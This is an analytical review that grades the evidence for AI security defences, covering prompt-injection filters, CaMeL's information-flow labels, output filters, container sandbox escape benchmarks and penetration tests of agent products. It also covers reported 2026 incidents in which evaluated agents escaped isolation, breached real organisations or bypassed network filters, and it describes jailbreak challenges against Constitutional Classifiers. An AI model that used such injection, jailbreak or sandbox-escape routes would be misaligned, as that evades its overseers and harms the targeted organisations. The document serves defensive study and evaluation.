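| Detector models | Independently tested | Failed against persistent attackers (49 to 94 per cent); PIGuard held a weak one to between 4.6 and 28 per cent |
| Hidden checks | Independently tested | Failed: MELON 71 to 95 per cent |
| Training to check actions against the request (RETA) | Author-tested | Below 10 per cent for each attack, on 40 cases |
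| Limits on the agent's actions | Progent and CaMeL independently tested; DRIFT and ROPE author-tested | Low rates against a weak attacker, with some loss of ordinary work |

Each grade applies to a kind of defence, and an individual product can merit a lower one. StruQ and Model Armor have been tested only by a team with ties to them, so a cautious assessor would mark the test's independence as doubtful while still recording the failure. A new detector that nobody outside its vendor has attacked starts at "author-tested", however many similar detectors have been retested. Those retests give its buyer good reason to expect a similar result, but the only way to check is to attack the new detector.

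## What is known about ordinary security controls, and does it carry over to AI?

The retested defences are specific to language models, but the catalogues also include many measures that companies used long before they had AI assistants, such as installing security updates, restricting access to files and keeping logs. People who recommend these measures for AI usually argue that they work in ordinary systems and so will work in AI systems too. That argument depends on evidence from ordinary systems, and there is less of it than the measures' long use suggests.

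### A ranking from eighteen studies

Woods and Seymour (2024) write in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* that no authority collects evidence on security controls and ranks them by effectiveness. To fill the gap, they gathered 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities. Each study had to relate the controls on real systems to harm from real attackers, so a laboratory test of how much malware an antivirus program detects did not qualify. The studies measured too many different things to average, so they looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top in individual studies.

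Attack surface management came first. It reduces the number of places where an outsider can try to get in, for example by closing unused network ports and tightening default settings. Patch cadence, the speed at which an organisation installs security updates, came second. The insurer Coalition found that customers with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33 per cent more likely to make a claim.

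The insurance broker Marsh asked firms which controls they had and compared the answers with their insurance claims. The table shows the claim rate of firms without each control divided by the rate of firms with it.

| Control | Ratio of claim rates |
|---|---|
| Hardening (tightening system settings) | 5.58 |
| Managing privileged accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring computers and other devices | 2.23 |
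| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Marsh ranked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, last of eleven controls. This is odd because a study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99 per cent. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms may apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face attackers with the resources to get round it. Marsh also examined each control separately, so other differences between the firms may have distorted the ratios.

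Backups show a similar gap between having a control and benefiting from it. Firms with backups were no less likely to pay a ransom than firms without them, but firms that could recover paid in 65 per cent of incidents, while firms that could not paid in 84 per cent. Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. A check that records only whether a control is installed would miss most of that difference.

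Woods and Seymour both list an affiliation with Coalition, and Woods also works at the University of Edinburgh. Their article declares no potential conflict of interest, although Coalition's own claims report is among the 18 studies and supplied the 33 per cent figure. They discuss commercial bias in general and are somewhat reassured that the top-ranked measures are maintenance tasks rather than products. The "searchlight effect", as they call it, may be a more serious problem. Many of the studies used scans from outside the firm, which can detect open ports and outdated software but not most internal controls, so the ranking partly reflects what is easy to measure.

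CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, a review by researchers at Indiana University, produced a rather different list. The researchers looked for systematic studies whose methods they could trust, found three, and gave each safeguard a point for every study that supported it. Three of their top twelve safeguards are forms of multi-factor authentication, and general patching is not among the twelve. Although this review counts endorsements and the other compares claim rates, a company deciding what to do first gets conflicting advice from the two.

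### Why a useful control can look harmful

Field data are also hard to interpret because firms do not adopt controls at random. *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) models harm as caused by a firm's security, its exposure and the threat it faces. Researchers cannot observe these factors directly, so they infer them from indicators. If they compare only security and harm, firms that spend more on security or install updates can appear to suffer more break-ins.

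Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and criminals attack half of them heavily and the other half rarely. A control halves the risk of an incident for every firm that has it. Most of the heavily attacked firms buy it, and most of the others don't.

| | Firms with the control | Incidents | Firms without it | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily attacked | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Rarely attacked | 100 | 2 (2%) | 400 | 16 (4%) |
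| All firms | 500 | 82 (16.4%) | 500 | 56 (11.2%) |

In the bottom row, firms with the control have nearly 50 per cent more incidents than firms without it. Comparing firms that face the same threat would correct the error, provided the researcher knows which firms those are.

Differences in detection can also distort the comparison. Suppose the control is a monitoring system, and firms without it notice only half of their incidents. Those firms would report 28 incidents instead of 56, and the control would appear to almost triple the risk. Even among heavily attacked firms, the monitoring system would show no benefit, because 20 per cent of them would report an incident with or without it.

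Real surveys show the same pattern. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) used an official survey of Israeli businesses to study 993 firms that knew of a 2017 government security directive. In the uncorrected data, each additional control was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident. Many firms had probably bought controls after an attack, so the researchers used full implementation of the directive as a sign that a firm had acted earlier. The directive was issued about two years before the period the survey asked about.

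With this correction, each additional control reduced the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. For the riskiest firms, adopting six basic controls, including prompt updates and two-factor authentication, reduced it from 80 to 42 per cent. This estimate of a 38-point fall is imprecise, and a 95 per cent interval calculated from the published standard error runs from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5. The survey counted attempted attacks that a firm had to handle as well as successful ones. The correction also assumes that firms which followed the directive differed only in their controls, but their staff may have been more careful in ways the survey did not ask about.

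The puzzle still appears in *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), an analysis of Canadian businesses. Firms with one or two security employees were about 7 percentage points more likely to report an incident in 2021 than firms with none (p = 0.07). Firms may hire a specialist after an attack, or the specialist may notice incidents others would miss. Both explanations are more plausible than the idea that hiring a specialist attracts criminals.

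### Reconstructed incidents and unverifiable claims

Researchers can avoid comparing unlike firms by studying individual attacks and asking what would have stopped them. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) did this for a UK government certification scheme with five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. It used a security company's reports on 50 real incidents, of which 45 had enough detail. For each of those 45, a researcher drew a tree of the events that led to the harm and marked where a control could have blocked the next step. A second researcher reviewed the tree.

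They judged that the scheme's controls alone could have stopped 25 of the 45 attacks at the earliest stage. Stopping another 19 would have also required measures outside the scheme, such as staff training or logging, and stopping the remaining one would have required only outside measures. Firewalls and secure configuration were each relevant in 39 incidents. Security updates were relevant in 19, the fewest of the five controls.

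This agrees with Woods and Seymour about tightening configurations but gives patching a smaller role. The sample may explain some of the difference, because many of the attacks began with a deceptive email, and an attack that a timely update had already stopped would not have produced an incident to study. The figures of 25 and 19 are also expert judgements about what would have happened, since nobody installed the controls and repeated the attacks. The study therefore supports a grade of "argued" and not "field-tested", although the incidents were real.

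An earlier study of the same scheme was less closely based on real attacks. It applied 200 randomly chosen vulnerabilities to four imaginary firms, found that 137 affected them, and concluded that the controls at least partly mitigated 98.5 per cent of those. Woods and Seymour object that attackers do not choose vulnerabilities at random, that only about 5 per cent are ever exploited, and that the study assumed prompt patching, which often does not happen.

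The CIS Controls, a popular American list, had even less public evidence behind them when Groš examined their promoters' claims in *A Critical View on CIS Controls* (2019). The version he reviewed had 20 controls and 171 sub-controls. The promoters said the US State Department had found "remarkable alignment" between the list and 3,085 attacks it had experienced, and had cut "vulnerability-based risk" by more than 88 per cent across 85,000 systems. Groš could find no published data behind these claims and no explanation of how anyone had measured alignment or risk, so he concluded that nobody could independently verify them. He did not test the controls himself, so his review does not show whether they work. The evidence has since improved somewhat, because CIS's own Community Defense Model is one of the three studies that met the Indiana researchers' standard.

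### What insurers reported for 2025

Recent insurance figures are plentiful but seldom isolate the effect of a single control. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that Coalition's average claim fell by 19 per cent in 2025, to $116,000, which Coalition credited to stronger security and faster responses. At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026) reports a record average claim of $221,000 for the same year. The two insurers have different customers and may count losses differently, so a fall in one insurer's average claim is weak evidence that its customers' controls are working.

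At-Bay's data on how attackers got in are more useful. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*, attackers entered through a virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to reach a company's systems from outside, in 73 per cent of ransomware claims with a known entry point. The share in 2023 was 38 per cent. This fits the high ranking of attack surface management, but nobody can calculate how much a VPN added to customers' risk without knowing how many of them had one.

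Over eight years, the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers paid out a share of their premiums that was on average 29 per cent lower than the market's, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI. The paper argues that accurate pricing cannot explain the whole difference, and that the controls these insurers require and the guidance they give must also help. But it lists careful selection of customers as another cause, and the payout figures cannot separate the effect of selection from that of controls and guidance. The paper also acknowledges that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers improve security.

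### The transfer argument, control by control

Woods and Seymour give the example of a fraudster who impersonates an executive with a generated video. The fraudster doesn't have to break into the company's network, so none of the controls Woods and Seymour reviewed would help. Similarly, evidence that a control works applies to attacks on AI only if the attacker still has to get past that control.

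**Patching** carries over easily to the server that runs a model. An attacker can exploit a known software flaw to run a program on the server and copy the model's files. An update that removes the flaw blocks this route, whatever the server holds. The mechanism and the direction of the effect therefore carry over, but the 33 per cent figure describes Coalition's customers and may not hold for a company that runs AI servers.

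The record doesn't cover everything people call a patch. When the email assistant obeys the note about the annual reconciliation, there is no faulty line of code to replace. The developer can only retrain the model, and the company then needs new tests. Closing ports protects the server as it would any other, but an attacker can still reach the assistant through the inbox, which the company has to keep open for the assistant to work.

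**Access control** carries over only in part. An outsider who tries to log in to the mail system still needs a password and second factor, so the evidence on multi-factor authentication applies. But a prompt injection needs no login. If it gets the assistant to request the payment records through the employee's account, the server confirms that the account has permission and returns them. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without authority tricks it into using its own.

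Restricting the assistant's permissions still helps. If it has a separate account that cannot open the payment records, no wording in an email can make the server release them to that account. The server enforces the rule without interpreting the email, and a sandbox's network rules work the same way. However, an assistant in the accounts department needs some of those records for its work, and the server cannot tell whether a request for them reflects the employee's wishes or the outsider's. Marsh's ratio of 2.92 for managing privileged accounts does not measure this kind of misuse.

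Logging may also fail to reveal that an outsider is influencing an AI assistant. A monitoring system may raise an alarm when an unknown program starts copying files, but the assistant uses its normal tools and an approved account, so the log shows routine actions such as opening a record and sending an email. To find out why the assistant took those actions, an investigator would also need a record of the text it had read beforehand, which a conventional access log does not contain. Logs are still useful for working out afterwards what left the company.

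**Input filtering** carries over to AI least well, although ordinary software has an excellent remedy for a similar problem. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, pasting whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by another command may get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this by sending the database a command with a blank in it, then sending the visitor's text separately. The database works out the command's structure before the text arrives, so the text can only fill the blank.

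This works because database commands have a strict grammar. Natural language has no grammar that separates data from commands, so "Please forward this to Anna" may be an instruction to the assistant, a request to the employee or a sentence in a quoted message. Spotlighting's markers are meant to supply the missing boundary, but the retests showed that the model can still act on the text between them.

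The spam filter is a closer comparison for the injection filter, since both estimate how suspicious a message looks. Marsh's modest ratio of 1.56 for email filtering covers all the attacks its clients faced, many probably sent in bulk. An attacker who wants one company's payment records, by contrast, can keep rewriting an email until it gets through.

### When "argued" is a fair grade

A recommendation to patch AI servers deserves the grade "argued", because anyone can follow the attack step by step and see that the update blocks it as it would on other servers. Evidence from ordinary systems also supports patching, though it is imperfect. Woods and Seymour note that none of their studies was a randomised trial, but they consider correlations reliable enough when technical understanding supports them, and patching has both the correlation and the technical understanding. If the only support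 were a statement like the State Department's 88 per cent, the grade should be "asserted", because readers would have no method or data to check.

Patching an AI server comes close to counting as field-tested against theft through a known software flaw, because an AI server is still a server. But the studies do not report results for AI servers separately, and there is almost no comparable field data on attacks against AI; Garraghan found at most six actual incidents. It is therefore safer to give patching AI servers the lower grade, with a note that the argument for it is strong.

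The grade has to be specific to a threat as well as a control. Grading access control as "argued" is fair when the threat is an outsider with a stolen password. When the threat is prompt injection, the grade is fair for the claim that the assistant cannot open records its account has no right to open, but not for the claim that access control stops the assistant from misusing records it may open, because access control allows those requests.

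An analogy is also less useful once someone has tested the AI control directly. Before the retests, a vendor could reasonably have cited the record of spam filters to support an injection filter, but the retests are now better evidence about such a product.

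## Do controls enforced outside the model have stronger evidence?

A server can firmly protect payment records that the email assistant has no right to open. Several newer defences aim to protect the records the assistant does need about as firmly. Their designers assume that an attacker will eventually deceive the model, so they use ordinary program code to limit what a deceived model can do.

One reason to enforce controls outside the model is that attackers can try repeatedly. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers who planted instructions in coding tasks succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. A fixed rule in program code gives the same result for the same request,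 however many times an attacker repeats it.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides the assistant's work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out written instructions. Suppose the employee writes, "Find the latest invoice from Harlow Supplies and email the total to Anna." The invoice contains an outsider's hidden instruction to forward last month's payment records.

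1. The planning model sees the employee's request but not the inbox. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and sends it to Anna.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and fetches the invoice. It labels the text with its source, an outside sender, and with the people who may see it.
3. A second model reads the invoice and answers the question "What is the total?" This model has no tools, so if it obeys the hidden line, the most it can do is return a wrong answer.
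4. The interpreter labels the answer as derived from the invoice, and anything computed from the answer gets the same label.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter compares the labels on the recipient and the content with a written policy. The recipient came from the employee and Anna may see the invoice, so the message goes out.

The program never opens the payment records, so the hidden line cannot get them sent. Information-flow control means labelling data and checking the labels before each action.

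The labels matter more if the employee writes "Pay the Harlow invoice". The program has to take the account number from the invoice, and an attacker could put their own number there without changing the plan. A policy can require every payment's account number to come from a trusted source. The interpreter would then refuse the payment or ask the employee to confirm it.

CaMeL is therefore meant to guarantee that untrusted text cannot add an action to the program, and that data with the wrong label cannot reach an action that a policy protects. This holds only under several assumptions:

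- The planning model sees only trusted text. If the employee pastes a malicious email into the request, the attacker can influence the plan.
- Every piece of data gets the right label when it enters the system.
- The policies forbid the right things. A policy that accepts any account number does not protect payments.
- The interpreter never loses track of a label.

The guarantee does not cover some harms even if all of this holds. A false statement in an email can still produce a misleading summary, because no action is involved. The CaMeL paper also showed that the system can leak information through side channels, indirect signs such as whether a program stops with an error.

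A fixed plan can also offer less protection than it seems to. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports tests in which one task told the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. With the policy checks switched off, whoever wrote the file could choose the action.

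### What has been proved

Ordinary code can be checked mathematically, but nobody has published a proof that CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels correctly. CaMeL's developers called such a proof a crucial direction for further work. Garby and colleagues later found gaps in the tracking.

One gap is a problem that computer scientists described decades ago. Suppose a program sets a note to "large balance" and changes it to "small balance" only if the account holds less than £10,000. If the account holds more, the program skips the change, and the interpreter never labels the note as secret. The note now reveals something about the balance, yet the program can email it as public information. Another gap was that when a program inserted untrusted text into a longer piece of text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted. Neither gap is a ready-made attack, because an outsider does not write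 the program, but each breaks the assumption that the interpreter never loses a label.

Other designs do have proofs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives proofs, with every step checked by software, for simplified agents that follow a fixed plan. The proofs compare each agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. An agent counts as secure if an injection reveals only what an attacker could also have learned from the reference agent.

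A fence is a rule that takes tools away from an agent. One proof shows that a fence prevents certain injections from leaking anything if it removes every tool they could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. The proof covers injections that trigger a single action at a moment that doesn't depend on the secret, and assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Removing the tools later is unsafe, because an assistant that reads an email and opens the payment records before losing its ability to send could leak those records. The fence is a serious limitation for the accounts department, whose assistant could not send anything after reading an email, including a reply.

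Dongol also examined approvals, which the company already requires. An approval that permits "the next message" lets an injected message go out in place of the one the employee approved, whereas an approval that covers only the exact message blocks anything different. Software that shows the employee a draft and then allows whatever message comes next would satisfy the company's written rule but could still send an injected message.

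These proofs should be listed as "argued (proved)" for the simplified agents they describe. They don't cover harmful actions that leak nothing, mistakes by the planner, or agents whose model chooses each action as it goes. A control that blocks every action would also count as secure under these proofs, so Dongol advises checking separately whether the agent can still do its work.

### What the tests of CaMeL found

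That last check matters for CaMeL. The table compares its developers' results, as Narisetty and colleagues report them, with those of two outside teams. The second team's paper, *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), uses a benchmark of open-ended tasks. All the attacks were static.

| Tester | Tasks | Successful attacks with CaMeL | Tasks completed without the protection (per cent) | Tasks completed with it (per cent) |
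|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers | AgentDojo | None within their threat model | 84 | 77 |
| Garby and colleagues | 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo | 0 of 588 completed runs | 67 and 71 on two models | 38 on both |
| Li and colleagues | 60 open-ended tasks | None on four models | 10 to 60 | 0 on all four |

In the first and third rows, "without the protection" means no defence at all. Garby and colleagues instead compared CaMeL with and without its policy checks, which helps show where the protection comes from. With the checks off, attacks succeeded in only five of 622 attacked runs. In two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan would never contain, so locking the plan was enough to stop the attack. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

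This probably undervalues the checks. An attacker who knew the design would tamper with the details of permitted actions, such as account numbers, instead of trying to add new ones, and the policies exist to prevent that tampering. The completion rates are rough because there were only 16 tasks. Garby's team also has a stake in the comparison, since it built a rival agent that completed more tasks and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. No label can distinguish a genuine payment request from a false one if the user has told the agent to follow the file.

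CaMeL scores zero in the last row because every task in AgentDyn requires the agent to change its plan along the way, compared with only 6 of 97 tasks in AgentDojo. For example, a checkout page may ask the agent to log in first, but CaMeL writes its program before the agent sees the page, so the program doesn't include that step. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which may have removed one of CaMeL's ways to continue. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 works on defences and found that most also cannot support tasks that depend on outside content. A result of "no successful attacks" means little for the tasks in that row, because an assistant that does nothing is also secure.

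CaMeL did well against the adaptive attacker that Ma and colleagues used, but that attacker was weak. There is also little evidence for similar defences. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls, by attacking the language model that writes Progent's rules. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the adapted attack did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45 to 27 per cent.

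The test used one small model and one attack template. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the malicious request also made the agent less likely to obey it, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this approach, and nobody has peer-reviewed the results. Controls outside the model have better arguments and better results so far than injection filters, but they have not been tested against attackers as strong as those who defeated the filters.

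### An output filter that never leaked

A much simpler control seems to have an even better record. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations, one of which had no defence. The defended model's background instructions contained three secrets: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. The attacker, another language model posing as a user, sent ten attacks per round, then kept the most successful and revised them.

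Single defences that warned the model, marked user input or screened it leaked most or all of the secrets after 39 to 277 rounds. The output filter, a few lines of application code that block any response containing text from the background instructions, leaked nothing in 500 rounds. A configuration that combined it with all the other defences also leaked nothing. Deep and colleagues then ran each configuration three more times and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Six runs of 5,000 attacks would total 30,000, so the 15,000 may cover only one configuration.

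The larger problem is how Deep and colleagues counted leaks. The scoring program searched each response for the exact secrets and for exact phrases from the instructions, which is almost the same search that the filter performs. The filter would therefore have blocked any response that counted as a leak. If the model had spelled out the token letter by letter, both programs would have missed it. An encoded secret also scored zero, so the attacker, which learned from the scores, was never rewarded for extracting one. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that rewording and encoding can evade both the filter and the scoring. Their result is close to an implementation check, showing that the filter blocks the text it was written to block.

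Even a filter that caught encoded secrets would protect only fixed strings the company can list in advance. Payment records change daily, and the assistant has to send parts of them to suppliers, so an exact list would be hard to write and would block ordinary work. If a secret is a fixed string, the company can usually keep it out of the model's instructions, as Deep and colleagues recommend.

The claim that only output filtering held also depends on counting small fragments as leaks. When the researchers removed the filter from the combined configuration, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but none extracted a full secret. The highest score was 0.1, and a single secret scores 0.3. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools. The evidence grade is "author-tested" and applies to literal copies of known strings.

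### Sandboxes and the agents inside them

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, whatever instructions the model follows, as long as the agent cannot escape. Many developers use containers, which separate programs from one another but let them share the core of the host computer's operating system. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system and is usually harder to escape.

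*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford that measures how well AI agents escape from containers. In each of its 18 tasks, which have known weaknesses planted in them, an agent inside the container has to read a file stored outside it. A virtual machine surrounds the experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded in about half of their runs, mostly on the easier tasks, and many runs cost around a dollar. Neither model succeeded at the two hardest levels.

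Newer models surpassed these results within two months of publication. Claude Mythos Preview, with forty times the original computing budget per run, solved every task at least once. It crashed the sandbox in all 14 of its failed runs.

These results mainly measure how well agents exploit known weaknesses in containers. They show that a container with such a weakness will not reliably hold a capable agent, but not how well a correctly configured and updated one would. The tests also had no monitoring, which in a real company might interrupt a conspicuous escape attempt. Marchand and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to treat standard containers as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it.

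While the researchers were developing the benchmark, models found four unintended routes to the file. Two used default login details that the researchers had left in the surrounding virtual machine. If specialists building an escape test can overlook a configuration error like this, other companies probably can too.

### Two products under attack

IBM researchers found worse configurations in commercial products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, May 2026) describes two tests from 2025, one of an assistant that finds and fixes bugs in code on GitHub and the other of a platform where customers design their own agents.

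The coding assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those commands could start others, so the testers could run their own programs. In this case the design was at fault, because a list of command names does not control what the commands do. The container should then have limited the damage, but it allowed connections to an outside server and had access to internal storage with copies of other customers' projects.

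The platform deliberately let users run code, so its security depended almost entirely on isolation. Its containers had no limits on outbound connections and held internal certificates and system information. Data from earlier sessions remained in storage, where another user might find it.

The tests also show that organisational controls around an agent can miss attacks. The assistant's developers argued that anyone who tagged a bug report for the assistant had consented to everything it then did, but that person might not have seen all the instructions, because attackers could hide some in text that only the assistant would read. The existing monitoring raised no alarm because the suspicious activity came from a trusted internal service.

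Eykholt and colleagues had access to the coding assistant's source code and tested a copy isolated from real customers. They tested only two products, both unnamed, so the results don't show how common such faults are. IBM tests both its own systems and other companies', so it is unclear whether the testers were independent. The tests support the claim that missing isolation makes an attack much worse. Eykholt and colleagues recommend tighter sandboxes and network limits, but they did not repeat the attacks with those measures in place. There is a strong argument that a well-configured sandbox would have limited the attacks, but the tests did not measure by how much.

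### Unplanned tests in 2026

In 2026, isolation also failed at leading AI companies while they were testing and training agents. In 2024, OpenAI had reported a smaller incident in which its model o1 exploited a misconfigured service during a security test to read protected files.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The isolation was supposed to keep the agents apart and away from real targets, but as deployed, it did neither. These facts alone do not show whether the same design would have held if set up differently.

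Sources outside OpenAI support the account. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, and METR and Redwood Research both published reports. The four-day gap also suggests that OpenAI's monitoring was slow to connect the agents with the attack.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The control was the boundary between the test environment and the real world, and by Anthropic's own account the fault was in the configuration.

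On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The failure suggests that the filter, though in place, did not cover every way out of the network. It is harder to tell whether the gap came from the filter's design or its settings, and this account, too, comes from the company involved.

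Incidents like these cannot give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the runs in which isolation held. Companies may also miss some escapes or not disclose them. Still, one confirmed escape refutes a claim that a particular installation was secure.

### A sound design with an unchecked configuration

A virtual machine with no network connection cannot send email, however a prompt is worded. But this applies to a particular machine only if it really has no connection. If nobody has checked a company's configuration, the control should not count as validated for that company, even if the design is sound. The design can keep its grade, including "argued (proved)", while the installation gets a separate entry marked "unchecked".

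Confirming that a control runs as specified is stronger evidence of security for controls enforced outside the model than for the injection filter, whose specification covers only scores. If a sandbox's specification forbids every connection except the one to the mail server, confirming that the sandbox meets it rules out attacks that need any other connection.

Reading the settings is a weak way to confirm that an assistant's sandbox is isolated, since a default password or a forgotten storage folder may not appear among them. A better check is to run a harmless program inside the sandbox that tries to reach outside addresses, open other users' files and find data left over from earlier sessions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a published test of this kind, SandboxEval, which checks for data leaks, unauthorised file changes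 and unwanted network access in a framework for AI safety tests.

The company would have to repeat the check whenever someone changes the sandbox, and stronger agents may find routes that the tester's program did not try. Even after a perfect result, keeping the payment records out of outgoing email would depend on the assistant's permissions, the data labels and the employee who approves the message.

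## How well tested are the layered safeguards that developers deploy against misuse?

A sandbox cannot prevent harm that comes from the answer itself. Someone who asks a model how to make a nerve agent needs only text, so there is no tool call or network connection for the sandbox to block. The developer has to recognise the dangerous request or answer by its meaning, and controls of that sort did badly in the retests. Leading developers therefore use several of these controls at once, hoping that one will stop an attack that another misses.

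OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. While the model writes, classifiers monitor its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word) and can interrupt the answer. Other software scans certain conversations for unsafe output, and an automated system looks for suspicious patterns across conversations. OpenAI also reserves the most sensitive cyber and biology capabilities for users it trusts. Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its own filters, called Constitutional Classifiers.

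### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language that sets out permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they turn such a list into filters:

1. A language model with no training in refusal writes requests on every subject in the list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
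2. Software varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has descriptions of known jailbreaks in its prompt writes new ones.
4. The developers train two language models on this material, together with ordinary harmless text, to tell forbidden content from permitted content.

The input classifier reads the user's request, and the output classifier reads the answer as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

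When a new danger appears, the developers can add a rule and generate new examples. But both classifiers learn from the same list of rules, so both may well miss a danger that the list omits.

### The bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks because an untrained person would need reliable answers to many questions in a row to make a weapon.

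They invited 405 of 800 applicants and described the system's design to them. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Participants tried to get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions, although nine contained them for more than six.

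The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for a commercial product. The researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but the system sent up to 128 more tokens after each flag. An implementation check should have caught this.

Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. On a fixed set of machine-generated jailbreaks, some designed to get round classifiers, it cut the success rate from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. The bounty hunters never attacked this version, although the paper's abstract gives its refusal and cost figures alongside the hours of human testing.

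In February 2025, members of the public tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on the attempt. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline. The four shared $55,000. All 339 people had passed the first question, so the count apparently leaves out anyone who failed it.

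The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

A claimed bounty is good evidence of weakness, since attackers earn money only when the control fails. An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret, since people may have stopped trying because the system was strong or because the pay was poor. Anthropic paid $95,000 for the 4,720 hours of testing, or about $20 an hour, which may be too little to keep skilled testers working for long.

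The results also depend on what the organisers count as a success. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic asked for a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a gap. Many reports did succeed on some questions, with over 30 answering the easiest and four answering the hardest. But Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports had mostly exploited the grader, by making the question vaguer or the answer longer, and they doubt that many of the answers were useful.

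A draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks may provide a finer measure. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 for how much capability the attacker gains, how widely it works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Forum advises against relying on the scale before consultation closes on 21 December.

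### Later versions of the classifiers

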